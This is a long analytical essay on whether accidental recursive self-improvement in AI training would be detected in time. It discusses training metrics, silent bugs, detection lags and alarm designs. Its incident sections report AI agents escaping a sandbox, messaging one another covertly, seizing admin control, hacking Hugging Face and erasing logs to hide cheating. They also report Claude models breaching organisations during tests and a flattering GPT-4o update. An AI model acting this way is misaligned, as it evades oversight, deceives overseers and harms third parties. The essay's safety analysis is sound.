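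*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also concludes that most self-improvement loops saturate quickly, and that no system in actual use has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. It cites research in which models often made their reasoning worse when they tried to correct it without outside feedback. The paper's explanation, which is still a hypothesis, is that current models can't form an adequate description of their own workings. The hyperagents nevertheless made some progress by editing the code around a model, without access to its weights.

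Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, gives a simpler explanation in the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). People still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and AI isn't yet good enough at judging its own results. Without a way to separate good changes from bad ones, a self-improvement loop may stop after a single round. The published experiments avoid this problem because people supply the tests.

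Others see the beginning of the loop in how AI companies already work. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who said at GPT-5's launch in 2025 that the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", because the previous model had helped generate its training data. Google's use of AlphaEvolve to design chips is another example. The same article quotes Ege Erdil, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, who thought AI was still very far from doing fairly simple software engineering by itself. That assessment is now out of date, so the present limits may not be permanent.

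Jeff Clune, who helped create both the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, told Schlak that self-improving AI is now where image generation was a decade ago. Clune has a financial interest in optimism, since he co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI. But even he thinks it hasn't arrived yet, and he gives it about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and 50% within five.

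Much of the disagreement is about whether a process that depends on people counts as self-improvement. There is good evidence for feedback loops in which a company's models help its staff build better models. An accidental loop would have to run without staff choosing its problems and approving its changes, and nobody has shown that an autonomous loop like this can keep going.

### Is the bar for an accident falling?

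The code for a deliberate self-improvement loop has become much simpler. AutoML-Zero needed trillions of random programs to rediscover a basic learning method. The first hyperagent used a single call to a language model for each task, and its improver had two tools and an instruction to modify any part of the code. The model could already program, so the researchers didn't have to build that ability into the loop. The same would be true of a loop that started because an accident gave an agent write access to its own code and a useful test.

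The experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 suggests an even smaller accident. Almost the same program got better over several rounds with one model and worse with the other. Someone replacing the model in a stalled loop may need to change only one line in a settings file and may expect only slightly better answers, but that change could turn a loop that deteriorates into one that improves. This would cross the kind of threshold Gwern imagined, though the measured gains lasted only a few rounds.

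Such a loop would still be limited by its underlying model. Zhang and colleagues left out retraining because of its cost and complexity, but they suggest that future versions could rewrite their own training code and update the model. If engineers add that step, an accidental improvement could also make the model better at finding the next improvement.

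## Would the first step be visible in the training records?

In Gwern's story, the decisive change would have looked like a small bump even to someone watching the charts. Researchers can test this claim by checking the ordinary training records from the moment a network suddenly acquires an ability. In some of the cases they have studied, the loss curve had a visible bump, and in others it showed nothing.

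### What engineers record during a run

Besides the loss, engineers usually chart accuracy on test examples and the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the correction computed from the latest batch. In reinforcement learning, they also track the average reward. They periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and may run benchmarks on it.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes these signals as noisy and notes that engineers often compute them only periodically. They help people follow overall progress but were not designed to detect errors. In a 2026 conference talk, *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang still described the field as relying on such coarse signals.

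Each point on such a chart summarizes many results. A language model's loss, for example, is the average error over every token (a word or piece of a word) in a batch. If a change affects only a few tokens, it may shift the average less than random variation between batches does.

### Five tasks out of a thousand

Suppose a system regularly takes a test of 1,000 equally weighted tasks, and between two tests it begins to always solve five tasks that it never solved before. Its average score rises by half a percentage point. If it also solves 200 of the other tasks about half the time, luck on those 200 alone raises the average by at least that much between two tests about a third of the time, so the real gain looks like ordinary variation.

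The change is obvious when each task has its own chart. Five lines that had always been at zero jump to 100% and stay there. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because a system with a 5% chance of solving a task would solve it five times in a row only about once in three million tries. The test program has to score each task before it can compute the average, so the data for these charts already exists.

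Recognising that the change matters is harder. A system in training is supposed to start solving new tasks. If it goes from solving no tasks to solving 600 over 300 tests, it gains an average of two per test. If the gains come at random, about one test in 19 will show a burst of five or more newly solved tasks, which makes about 16 bursts during the run. The separate charts would show all 16, but not which one was important.

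### Abilities that arrive long after the training loss has settled

Gwern's program "groks" its new tasks. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used this word in *Grokking* for a network that learns the general solution to a problem long after memorising the training examples. Their networks had about 400,000 weights and learned small tables of operations such as division modulo 97, in which numbers return to 0 after 96.

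In one experiment, the network was trained on half of the table and tested on the other half. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the unseen half showed very little sign of improving until about step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

The training loss gave little warning because the network already answered almost every training example correctly. Gwern's program likewise has zero training loss on the tasks it groks. A team that looked only at training examples might not see even a small bump.

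Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the long wait. They trained a one-layer network to add two numbers modulo 113, and then took the finished network apart. It had learned to turn each number into an angle on a circle. For a given whole number k, the angle for a is 2πka/113. The network combines the angles for a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

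cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This is highest when c is the right answer. With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds the scores for five values of k. The five waves peak together only at the right answer.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They measured the network's error with only the parts of its calculation based on those five values, and again without those parts. Both measures changed steadily before test accuracy jumped at around 10,000 passes through the data. The network had first memorised the answers, then gradually built the circular method alongside them. Finally it lost the memorised answers, because the training code constantly shrank its weights. Test accuracy jumped in this last stage, when the method was already in place.

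So measurements inside a network can reveal a change well before its performance does. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had studied the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

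Grokking may also be rarer in ordinary training than in these experiments. Power and colleagues found that with more training data, accuracy on the training and test examples tended to rise together. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, so it isn't limited to arithmetic. But they did so deliberately, and could also remove it from the arithmetic tasks.

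### A new ability that left a bump

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 models for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) and found a sudden change that does show in the loss curve. The change involves induction heads, a type of attention head. Attention heads are the separate units that carry out a model's attention step. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the text and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next.

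In models with at least two layers, these heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or 1–2% of the way through for a large model. At the same time, the models became much better at using the earlier part of a text. Before the change, the probability they gave the right token was less than 1.2 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Afterwards it was about 1.5 times as high. The loss curve, which normally flattens as training goes on, also became steeper for a short time, which happened nowhere else in the run.

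This is the closest documented case to the step the argument depends on, because the models acquired a general ability to learn from the text in front of them. The bump was visible because the change affected so many predictions. Olsson and colleagues add that many other interesting abilities, such as arithmetic, would be "microscopic" on the loss curve.

A broad improvement is therefore likely to show up in an overall average. But a self-improvement loop may not need one to begin. Editing training code is a specialised skill that probably affects few tokens in ordinary text, so a jump in that skill might leave as little trace in the average as a jump in arithmetic skill.

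The loss curve can also hide a change because it records an average, in which gains and losses can cancel out. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after the induction heads formed. The model got better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

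When a model trains on only one task, averaging across tasks can't hide a sudden improvement. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small model trained only on a task that depended on induction heads. When these heads formed, the model's loss suddenly dropped to nearly zero and its accuracy reached 99.99%.

### Sudden changes under a smooth curve

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, asked whether a smooth loss curve conceals many sudden changes. They trained a network with 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers and measured its error on each of 5,000 answer digits every 20 training steps. Some digits required the network to carry a one from the previous column.

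The first analysis grouped digits whose loss curves had similar shapes. This largely separated the columns of the sum, but not the digits that needed a carry from those that didn't, so a separate chart for every digit was not enough to reveal the skill of carrying. Getting a digit right takes several skills, which the network may learn at different times, and the digit's loss curve combines their effects.

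The researchers' method, POLCA, splits the record further. Each training step changes all the weights at once, and this change can be written as a sum of movements in many separate directions. POLCA estimates how much the movement in each direction changed the error on each digit. The estimate is the slope of the error in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature. An older method does something similar for each weight.

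The table compares the methods. It counts a breakthrough as hidden if it began after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

| Record used to group the digits | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss on each digit, split by weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss on each digit, split by direction (POLCA) | 97.3% | 35.5% |

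The researchers also trained a model with 40 million weights on Wikipedia and found hidden breakthroughs in grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

These results make the thousand-task example less reassuring, since charting each task separately reveals a new skill only if some task depends mainly on it. They also suggest that hidden breakthroughs are a normal part of training, so finding one would be no reason for alarm.

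POLCA would be hard to use as a warning system. It needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and the researchers have tried it only on small models. It also discards directions that didn't reduce the loss over the whole run, and nobody can identify those directions until the run has finished.

### Are the jumps real?

Some apparent jumps may come from the way people score answers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody can predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that this emergence is a "mirage" that appears only with certain scoring methods.

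Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Its success rate rises to 11% at 80% accuracy per digit, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. Steady progress on the digits therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by sudden success.

If every jump were like this, the first step would be much easier to notice, because engineers could chart the partial scores and see an ability developing. But *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. This is good evidence that some abilities have real thresholds. It is weaker evidence about accidents, because the paper compares models of different depths and a model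 doesn't normally gain layers during a training run.

Both sides of the dispute seem to be partly right. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), smoother scores remove some jumps but not others. One sign of a real jump is that models differing only in their random starting weights can split into two distinct groups, one much better at a task than the other. A researcher who repeats a familiar experiment, as in Gwern's story, could therefore get an unusually capable model by luck. Comparing it with the earlier runs would be a good way to notice.

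### Why faults leave weak traces

If a bug starts the process, it might show up in the records before its consequences do, but the usual charts are poor at revealing such faults. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) identified 77 reproducible silent bugs among 1,168 problem reports about Keras, a widely used programming interface for neural networks. These bugs produced wrong behaviour without a crash or an error message.

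In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the training of five recent models in three software packages at Amazon. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent ones were in runs that had passed Amazon's checks for stable training.

In one case, the program stored the weights in the BF16 number format, and rounding erased most of the updates. In that format, a weight of about 0.02 can change only in increments of about 0.00012, so a change of 0.000005 has no effect. Of the sampled weights that should have changed in a training step, 92% stayed the same, yet the loss looked normal.

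Another fault was obvious to anyone who knew what the loss should have been. When loading a model, the program swapped the rows and columns of some of its matrices, and the loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss then fell, as it normally does, and the run passed the stability checks because they didn't test the loss value.

Much smaller deviations can be seen when there is a good reference run for comparison. After another fault, the loss of a resumed run differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from one another by at most 0.02%. A bump that looks like noise on a single loss curve may stand out when compared with a repeat of the same run.

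Hardware faults can also cause a bump in the loss. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), a brief artificial fault caused a sharp spike in the size of the weight changes. The loss then rose briefly and settled slightly above its previous level. The faulty processor core in Gwern's story is also a hardware fault, but it gives the program extra resources instead of damaging its weights.

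### Checking the rules instead of the charts

Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent errors with known causes and traced 64% of them to users' own code or the training framework. They then built TrainCheck, a program that learns rules from examples of correct training and checks them during a run. One rule is that copies of the same weights on different processors must stay identical.

In a test on 20 real errors that had been reproduced, TrainCheck detected 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together caught only two, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning. When TrainCheck learned its rules from five or six programs, its false-alarm rate on programs without known bugs was below 2%.

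People had already found and explained these errors, so TrainCheck might do worse on unknown ones. According to *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), no general detector can catch every silent bug, because what counts as correct depends on the function and its inputs.

TrainCheck checks for broken rules, which is a more serious limitation in the accidental case. Fixing a bug normally makes a program follow more of the rules, so an accidental repair would probably trigger no alert. TrainCheck might find the original bug first, but then somebody would fix it deliberately. A wrong file path that put a model's answers into its own training data might not break any rules either, because all the calculations could still be correct.

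Watching only for sudden improvement has the opposite problem of raising too many alarms, because rapid improvement is normal in a healthy run. Jiang and colleagues applied standard statistical methods for finding anomalies to the usual charts and got numerous alarms throughout training however they tuned the methods, partly because the loss was falling fast.

An engineer who notices a sudden gain will have more ordinary explanations for it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes faults that make the records look better. If test questions leak into the training data, the benchmark score rises without a matching gain in ability. A model can also raise its reward by exploiting a flaw in how the program calculates it. It is sensible to check for these faults first, but a busy team could dismiss a real gain as one of them.

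### Which first steps could nobody see?

Some first steps can't show up in any measure of performance, because they don't affect performance yet. If someone accidentally gives an agent permission to edit its own training code, the permission doesn't affect any score until the agent uses it. A person or a program could still find the change in the settings file.

A record of the first improvement alone cannot directly show whether the loop will accelerate, because measuring the gain ratio k takes at least two rounds.

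The bump in Gwern's story is hidden only in the usual charts. Separate results for each class of tasks would show a sudden gain on one of them, provided that the tests included it. If the network had already memorised its training examples, the tests would also need new ones. Most of this information takes little storage, and much of it exists before the software averages it.

The internal changes behind a new ability are often easy to find once investigators know which ability appeared. They can then search the checkpoints for the moment when it began to form, as Nanda and colleagues did. Before they know which ability to look for, they would have to pick out one important change from many harmless ones without knowing what it looked like.

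## How long have real errors in AI training and testing gone unnoticed?

AI companies have published accounts of several faults with enough dates to calculate the detection lag, the time between the start of a fault or unwanted behaviour and its discovery by the people responsible. The known lags run from one night to about three months. In several cases somebody saw an early sign of trouble but didn't realise what it meant.

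### A reversed reward that trained overnight

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a real accident at OpenAI that had much in common with the night in Gwern's story. The researchers were training a language model to write cheerful text, using people's ratings as the reward. While tidying the code, they introduced a bug that reversed the reward's sign.

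The reward was a rating minus a penalty for straying too far from ordinary language. Reversing the sign of the whole reward would normally produce gibberish, because the model would get a higher reward for straying. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out and the penalty still worked as intended. The model kept writing natural sentences while training pushed it towards the lowest possible ratings. The instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

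The researchers were asleep and noticed the error only after the run had finished. The raters presumably saw the text during the night but had no way to stop the training. The researchers suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line, would have prevented the problem.

So a small bug can make an unsupervised training run produce coherent but unintended results. This fault was obvious to anyone who read a sample of the output, but a slight improvement in a program's performance would not be. The same project also had a less obvious problem. When the quality of the ratings dropped, the researchers often found out only after a run had ended, sometimes well after.

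### Faults that users noticed before the tests did

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of several changes, not to a coding error. Each change had looked beneficial alone, and one added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

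OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday users' feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem with flattery clear. Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the new version because the automatic tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. People have little reason to investigate a change that looks like an improvement, so they might not question an unexplained jump in a program's score either.

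Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that lasted longer. On 5 August 2025, the company began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, which made the answers worse. Users complained that month, but Anthropic couldn't tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how it distributed requests among its servers made the problem much more common. In the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests.

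By then the complaints had led Anthropic to investigate, and it found two more bugs, introduced on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes made the program discard the most probable next word. Anthropic's tests had missed all three bugs, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

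The third bug appeared after engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a related error. They removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the error's root cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. That fault had stayed hidden for about eight months. The argument that a bug could accidentally start self-improvement relies on hidden interactions like this one, although here the result was a worse model.

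A research experiment has no customers to complain about it, but staff who use the system can partly take their place. In a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that the most concerning behaviour it saw in the early pilot appeared when employees used the model in complex settings, not in its evaluations. Staff could notice an accident this way only if they were using the system when it happened, and nobody was using HQU.

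### Graders that could read the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It can reveal that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. If a grader penalizes something in this reasoning during reinforcement learning, training may teach the model to keep doing it without writing it down. Developers therefore try to hide the chain of thought from the code and models that grade answers.

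In the same risk report, published in April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of scientific and technical tasks. The error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the error began at least about two months before the disclosure, though staff may have discovered it some time before reporting it.

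*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that this was at least the second independent error of its kind. An earlier one exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, near the end of training. Redwood guesses that someone who knew the reasoning shouldn't be there would probably have found the larger error by reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received.

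The arithmetic supports that guess. If 8% of samples are affected, the chance that a random 100 include none of them is about one in 4,000. If 0.01% are affected, the chance that a random 100 include any is only about 1%, so a small audit would almost certainly have missed the earlier error.

Redwood's post also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. Despite its reputation for care on this point, OpenAI had made the mistake too, and found out only when it built a system to detect such grading automatically and ran it on past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (recorded attempts at tasks) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. How long the error went unnoticed is harder to establish.

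The error's effect was still uncertain after it was found. OpenAI found no clear effect of the reasoning on the grader's scores, and its measure of how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood's reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. Both checks could have missed a small effect. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model mentioned a dangerous goal and got a lower score for it. That would be about one in 67,000 of all trajectories, too few to change either measurement noticeably but perhaps enough to teach the model not to mention such goals.

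This fault let text from the model reach the code that determined its weight changes, although the developers had meant to keep the two apart. A self-improvement loop would need this kind of accidental connection. A habit learned this way could also pass to later models, as the goblins did. But the connection gave the models no way to improve how they learned.

### Three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

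In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that its staff had seen related activity three times before the attack.

In mid-May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service. Around 26 May, an internal team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the messages again, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the service fail, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, made several fixes and let the tests resume on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for such incidents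 still didn't know how significant the messages were. On 8 July, agents accessed the internet again.

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about other agent activity prompted OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it found stolen login details that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, so it might well have connected the intrusion to OpenAI without the alert.

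OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of the early signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out all three warnings. OpenAI had an automatic reviewer for its commercial products but did not run it during the tests. When the company later ran it on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

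The messages created a weak accidental loop. During the weeks when the messages and the unintended internet access were available, OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack. On 8 July, after the company restricted the service, agents using that model found a new way to exchange messages. It is uncertain how much their training contributed. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of the service.

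Results from one run therefore helped later runs, without anyone planning it. But the agents were accumulating access and information, and nothing in the report suggests that they changed how OpenAI trained them.

OpenAI also found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating. The models' written reasoning openly described these attempts, which makes them easier to find. If a model did the same without mentioning it, the cheating could go unnoticed for much longer.

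### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. In response, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, which the models treated as part of the exercise. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July (Fortune, 2026).

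The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count that six of 141,006 test runs involved an intrusion, four of them into the same organisation. The evidence had been available since April, and Anthropic found it within two days of starting to look.

Random spot checks would have been a poor substitute for that search, because only about one run in 23,500 was affected. Somebody choosing runs at random would have had to read roughly 15,000 for an even chance of finding an affected one. Relying on the victims to report the intrusions wouldn't have been reliable either, since two of the three organisations hadn't noticed them, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

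### The lags side by side

Each lag in the table ends when the company recognised the fault, or at the first fix if the company gave no earlier date.

| What went wrong | Began | Found | What revealed it | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward sign at OpenAI | during one run, by 2019 | end of that run | researchers saw the finished model | at most one run, apparently overnight |
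| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | user feedback and monitoring | 3 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | late August to 4 September | user complaints | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Wrong characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | by 2 September | investigation after user complaints | up to 8 days |
| Claude's most probable word discarded | 25 or 26 August 2025 | by 4 September | investigation after user complaints | up to 10 days |
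| Anthropic's reward code saw reasoning | by February 2026 | by April | not established | not established |
| OpenAI's grader saw reasoning | before the 2026 disclosure | 2026 | purpose-built scan of past runs | not established |
| OpenAI's agents exchanged messages | 12 May 2026 | about 26 May | an internal team | 2 weeks, or 10 until OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | internal alert, then comparison with the victim's findings | 9 days |
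| Claude's intrusions during tests | April 2026 | 23–24 July | review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 12 to 16 weeks |

Some of these lags depend on when the count starts. The flattery in GPT-4o was already there when the expert testers tried it, so counting from the end of training would give a lag of more than three days.

The table leaves out errors that nobody has found, and some of those may already have lasted longer than any it lists. Companies also choose which faults to publish, and customers or victims already knew about several of the faults in the table. Typical lags could therefore be much longer. They could also be much shorter, since engineers catch many faults within minutes and have no reason to write about them. Research on silent errors confirms that they are common in training, but we can't estimate an average lag from ten published cases.

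None of these cases was recursive self-improvement. Most of the faults made a system worse or led it to do something forbidden, and people complain about both. A system that got better might attract less attention. But a self-improvement loop might be easier to notice because its effects would grow, while those of a misconfigured server can stay the same for weeks.

### How far could a loop get in that time?

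The next table shows how many times more capable a system would become if a loop ran undetected for as long as some of these faults did and capability doubled at a steady rate.

| Time undetected | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 2 weeks | Doubling every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (GPT-4o) | 1.02 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 9 days (Hugging Face) | 1.07 | 1.6 | 512 |
| 4 weeks (wrong servers) | 1.24 | 4 | 268 million |
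| 14 weeks (Claude's intrusions) | 2.1 | 128 | 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |

The loop would run out of computing power or easy improvements long before reaching the largest numbers, so they are not predictions. They show only that those limits, rather than detection, would stop its growth. A loop that kept gaining 5% a minute would double about 34 times during eight hours of sleep, so even an overnight detection lag would be too long.

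At the other extreme, a loop that doubled capability every three months would double it only about once during the longest known lag in the table. If capability doubled every two weeks, a lag of a few days would do little harm, but a three-month lag could be disastrous.

A growing effect becomes easier to see, so assuming a fixed lag before detection is too pessimistic in one respect. Anthropic struggled to interpret the complaints when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, and complaints spiked after the share began to rise towards 16%. An increase from 0.8% to 16% is 20-fold, or a little over four doublings. If the effects of a self-improvement loop also had to grow 20-fold before anyone recognised them, that would take about two months if they doubled every two weeks, but only about four days if they doubled daily.

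After people notice an error, they still need time to act. OpenAI began to withdraw the GPT-4o update the day after the problem became clear, and the full withdrawal took about another 24 hours. Anthropic deployed its fix for requests sent to the wrong servers six days after complaints spiked, and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September. After the 19 July alert, OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down the work it knew of that used models from the research model's family, and on 29 July it found another version still running.

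A loop that doubled every day would grow fourfold in the two days it took to withdraw GPT-4o, and about a thousandfold in the ten days between OpenAI's alert and the last of those shutdowns. If it doubled every two weeks, it would grow by only about 64% in ten days.

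## Which signals could reveal the loop in time?

A warning comes in time if people can still stop the loop when they act on it. This depends on three quantities. The check interval T is the longest time that can pass before somebody, or a monitoring program, looks for the signal. The response delay R is the time from that check until the system has stopped. The doubling time D is how long the loop takes to double the system's capability. In the worst case, the loop starts just after a check, and before it stops it has multiplied capability by

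2<sup>(T + R)/D</sup>

If T + R is ten days, this factor is 1.06 when capability doubles every 120 days, 2 when it doubles every ten days and about 1,000 when it doubles daily. To keep the growth below 10%, T + R has to be less than about 14% of the doubling time. That allows 16 days if capability doubles every 120 days, but a little over three hours if it doubles daily.

The formula is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the first check reveals the loop. If each check has a 50% chance of revealing it, detection takes one more interval on average. The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but an accelerating loop's doubling time shrinks. A loop that gains 5% on the first day would grow 2.7-fold in 20 days by this formula, but with a returns exponent p of 2 it would grow 9.6-fold.

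### Response times at OpenAI

OpenAI has greatly shortened its detection delays since the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026, a model in training used a configuration mistake to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents had escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is a weaker test than the September incident because the designers already knew about the attack.

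In November, OpenAI said it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). If the whole process takes 20 minutes, a loop that doubles capability every day grows by only 1% before it stops, and even one that gains 5% a minute grows less than threefold.

But these times apply to forbidden behaviour, which a program can be written to look for. An unexpected improvement breaks no rule, and a reviewer might need days to decide whether it matters. The monitoring covers OpenAI's frontier reinforcement-learning runs and tests, and its employees' use of Codex, so it could miss a small experiment of another kind. Extending it to everything would cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead at about 20%.

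### Why almost every alarm would be false

Accidental loops must be very rare, if they happen at all, so even a good signal would mostly raise false alarms. If one training run in 100,000 started such a loop, and a signal appeared in 90% of those runs and 1% of the harmless ones, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. If people investigated only when two such signals appeared together, and the false alarms were independent, about one in 13 would be real. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because an ordinary lucky repair could easily set off both.

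In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) warns that false alarms make people complacent. People also tend to stop double-checking a competent automated process after its first few results turn out to be right. A signal with many false alarms is therefore useful only if each alarm takes little effort to check.

### Improvements that speed up

The most direct sign of recursive self-improvement is that successive improvements grow larger or arrive faster, but people would have to let capability roughly double before they could be confident that a loop was accelerating. With a returns exponent of p, the percentage gain per round changes by a factor of 2<sup>p − 1</sup> whenever capability doubles. A loop that starts with gains of 5% would gain about 7.1% per round after one doubling if p is 1.5, and about 3.5% if p is 0.5. If the tests measure each gain only to within two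 percentage points, people would need to average several rounds to tell these cases apart.

Yudkowsky proposed an alarm of this kind in 2001, in the same work where he discussed Eurisko. He called it "controlled ascent", a built-in pause that lets the programmers catch up when self-improvement suddenly speeds up. In its simplest form, a counter records each new rule, improved rule, successful adjustment or discovery as one improvement. In his example, a Eurisko-like system normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, the counter alerts the programmers, saves the system and shuts it down. The counter checks the total after every improvement, because the system could change a lot within an hour. This brings T close to zero, and the automatic shutdown makes R very short.

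A more refined version counts the improvements since a programmer last confirmed that all was well. The team can then watch a fast run without interrupting it, or leave for two weeks without the system changing drastically. The programmers get a notice at 10,000 unconfirmed improvements. At 50,000 the system stops improving itself but stays on, and at 51,000 it shuts down.

Yudkowsky expected nearly every alert to be a false alarm about takeoff, but he still thought the counter would be useful because even a steep one-off gain should happen while the team is watching, not "unsupervised at 3 a.m." He recommended it for any self-improving system, however primitive.

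He also pointed out that counting improvements misses a takeoff in which they get better without becoming more frequent, or one that needs fewer than 50,000 of them. Fifty thousand improvements multiply capability by 1.65 if each raises it by 0.001%, but by about 148 if each raises it by 0.01%.

The alarm threshold also has to suit the system. Karpathy's autoresearch made 20 useful changes in two days, or ten a day. An alarm set at Yudkowsky's ratio, fifty times the normal rate, would require 500 useful changes a day. The program ran only about 350 experiments a day, so the alarm could never go off.

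A well-chosen counter might have stopped HQU, because its makers knew that it searched for improvements. But a counter would not stop a loop that nobody knew existed, because engineers have no reason to add one to an ordinary training job, where every change to the weights is supposed to be a small improvement.
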